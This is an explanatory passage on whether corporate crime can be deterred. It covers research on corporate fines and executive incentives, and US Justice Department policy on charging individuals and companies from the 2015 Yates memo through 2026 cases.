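*The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* reports that companies respond less to legal threats than might be expected, given that they weigh costs against profits and their executives have much to lose. In 2016 the criminologist Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues pooled the existing studies and found that results varied with the type of measure. Studies of combined measures, such as inspections with penalties, most consistently found less offending. This fits Braithwaite's mixture better than it fits any single remedy.

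Some evidence supports Coffee's view that managers and companies respond to different threats. In 1999 the economists Cindy Alexander and Mark Cohen found that crime was less common in American public companies whose top managers owned a larger share of the stock. Such managers bear part of any corporate fine through their shares. But they may differ from other managers in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that company fines deter crime when the people in charge lose money too.

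Werle describes theoretical and empirical economic research suggesting that penalties on the company alone can sometimes deter crime. No one has cleanly compared charging companies with charging people, because prosecutors choose their targets and researchers can count only the crimes that come to light. If a new policy leads companies to report more, recorded crime can rise even while actual crime falls.

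Jennifer Arlen, an American law professor, showed in the 1990s that fining companies can backfire. Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine and a one in ten chance of detection. An employee's crime costs it $10 million on average if it keeps quiet, but $100 million if it investigates and tells prosecutors, so a sensible company won't investigate. Reporting saves the company money only if the fine for companies that report is below $10 million, a discount of more than 90%.

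### American charging policy since 2015

In September 2015 Sally Yates, then the second most senior official at the Department of Justice, told prosecutors to concentrate on people. Yates (2015), in *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing*, admitted that it can be hard to prove what a senior executive knew, because such people may be insulated from daily operations. Her memo made several rules to compensate:

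- A company gets no credit for cooperating unless it hands over all the relevant facts about everyone involved, whatever their rank.
- Investigators look at individuals from the start.
- A settlement with the company does not protect its people, except in extraordinary circumstances.
- Prosecutors need a clear plan for the individual cases before they settle with the company, and must record their reasons if they charge nobody.

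In 2018 the Department relaxed the requirement, so companies had to identify only the people who were substantially involved. It restored the broader version in 2021. In 2022 it told prosecutors to try to finish investigating individuals before or at the same time as the company's case.

The second Trump administration has kept the emphasis on individuals and become more lenient to companies. According to Foley's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 1)* (2025), a Criminal Division memo of May 2025 promised companies more incentives to report themselves and fewer outside monitors. In March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first corporate enforcement policy to cover all criminal cases except antitrust. If a company reports its own misconduct, cooperates and puts things right, prosecutors will not charge it unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. To get full credit, the company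 must still disclose all the relevant facts about the individuals involved, according to Faegre Drinker's *The Department of Justice Introduces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

This is close to the discount that Arlen's argument calls for. It also resembles the bargain Fisse and Braithwaite proposed, because the company investigates its own people in return for leniency. But a prosecutor decides whether the company has done enough, and no judge supervises the result. In July 2026 prosecutors applied the policy to Campus Eye Management, which had reported suspected health-care fraud and kickbacks. They charged an executive and declined to charge the company, which agreed to compensate victims, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Sets Priorities for New National Fraud Enforcement Division* (2026).

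Despite the leniency, the Criminal Division's Fraud Section brought 15 corporate cases in 2025, more than the year before. The lawyer Sean Tonolli points out that it indicted three companies, which it had not done in 15 years. Wainstein (2026), in *DOJ Highlights 2025 Fraud Enforcement Activity*, reports that the section also charged more than 250 individuals that year. Many fraud defendants have no connection to large companies, so that total doesn't show how many were executives. A new National Fraud Enforcement Division has since taken over much of this work. In August 2026 its head, Colin McDonald (2026), in *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities*, listed corporate misconduct last of five priorities, after areas such as health care and customs fraud.

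Critics doubt that the Department is charging executives in place of the companies it spares. The newsletter *Corporate Convictions Have Plunged Under Trump* (The Intellectualist, 2026) contends that prosecutions of both executives and companies have fallen. Its main example is the online retailer Alibaba and its American payment processor, which agreed in June 2026 to pay $600 million over illegal drugs and pill presses sold on Alibaba's sites. Both companies accepted responsibility, and the Department agreed not to prosecute them. By late July prosecutors had announced no charges against any individual, though they may still bring some.
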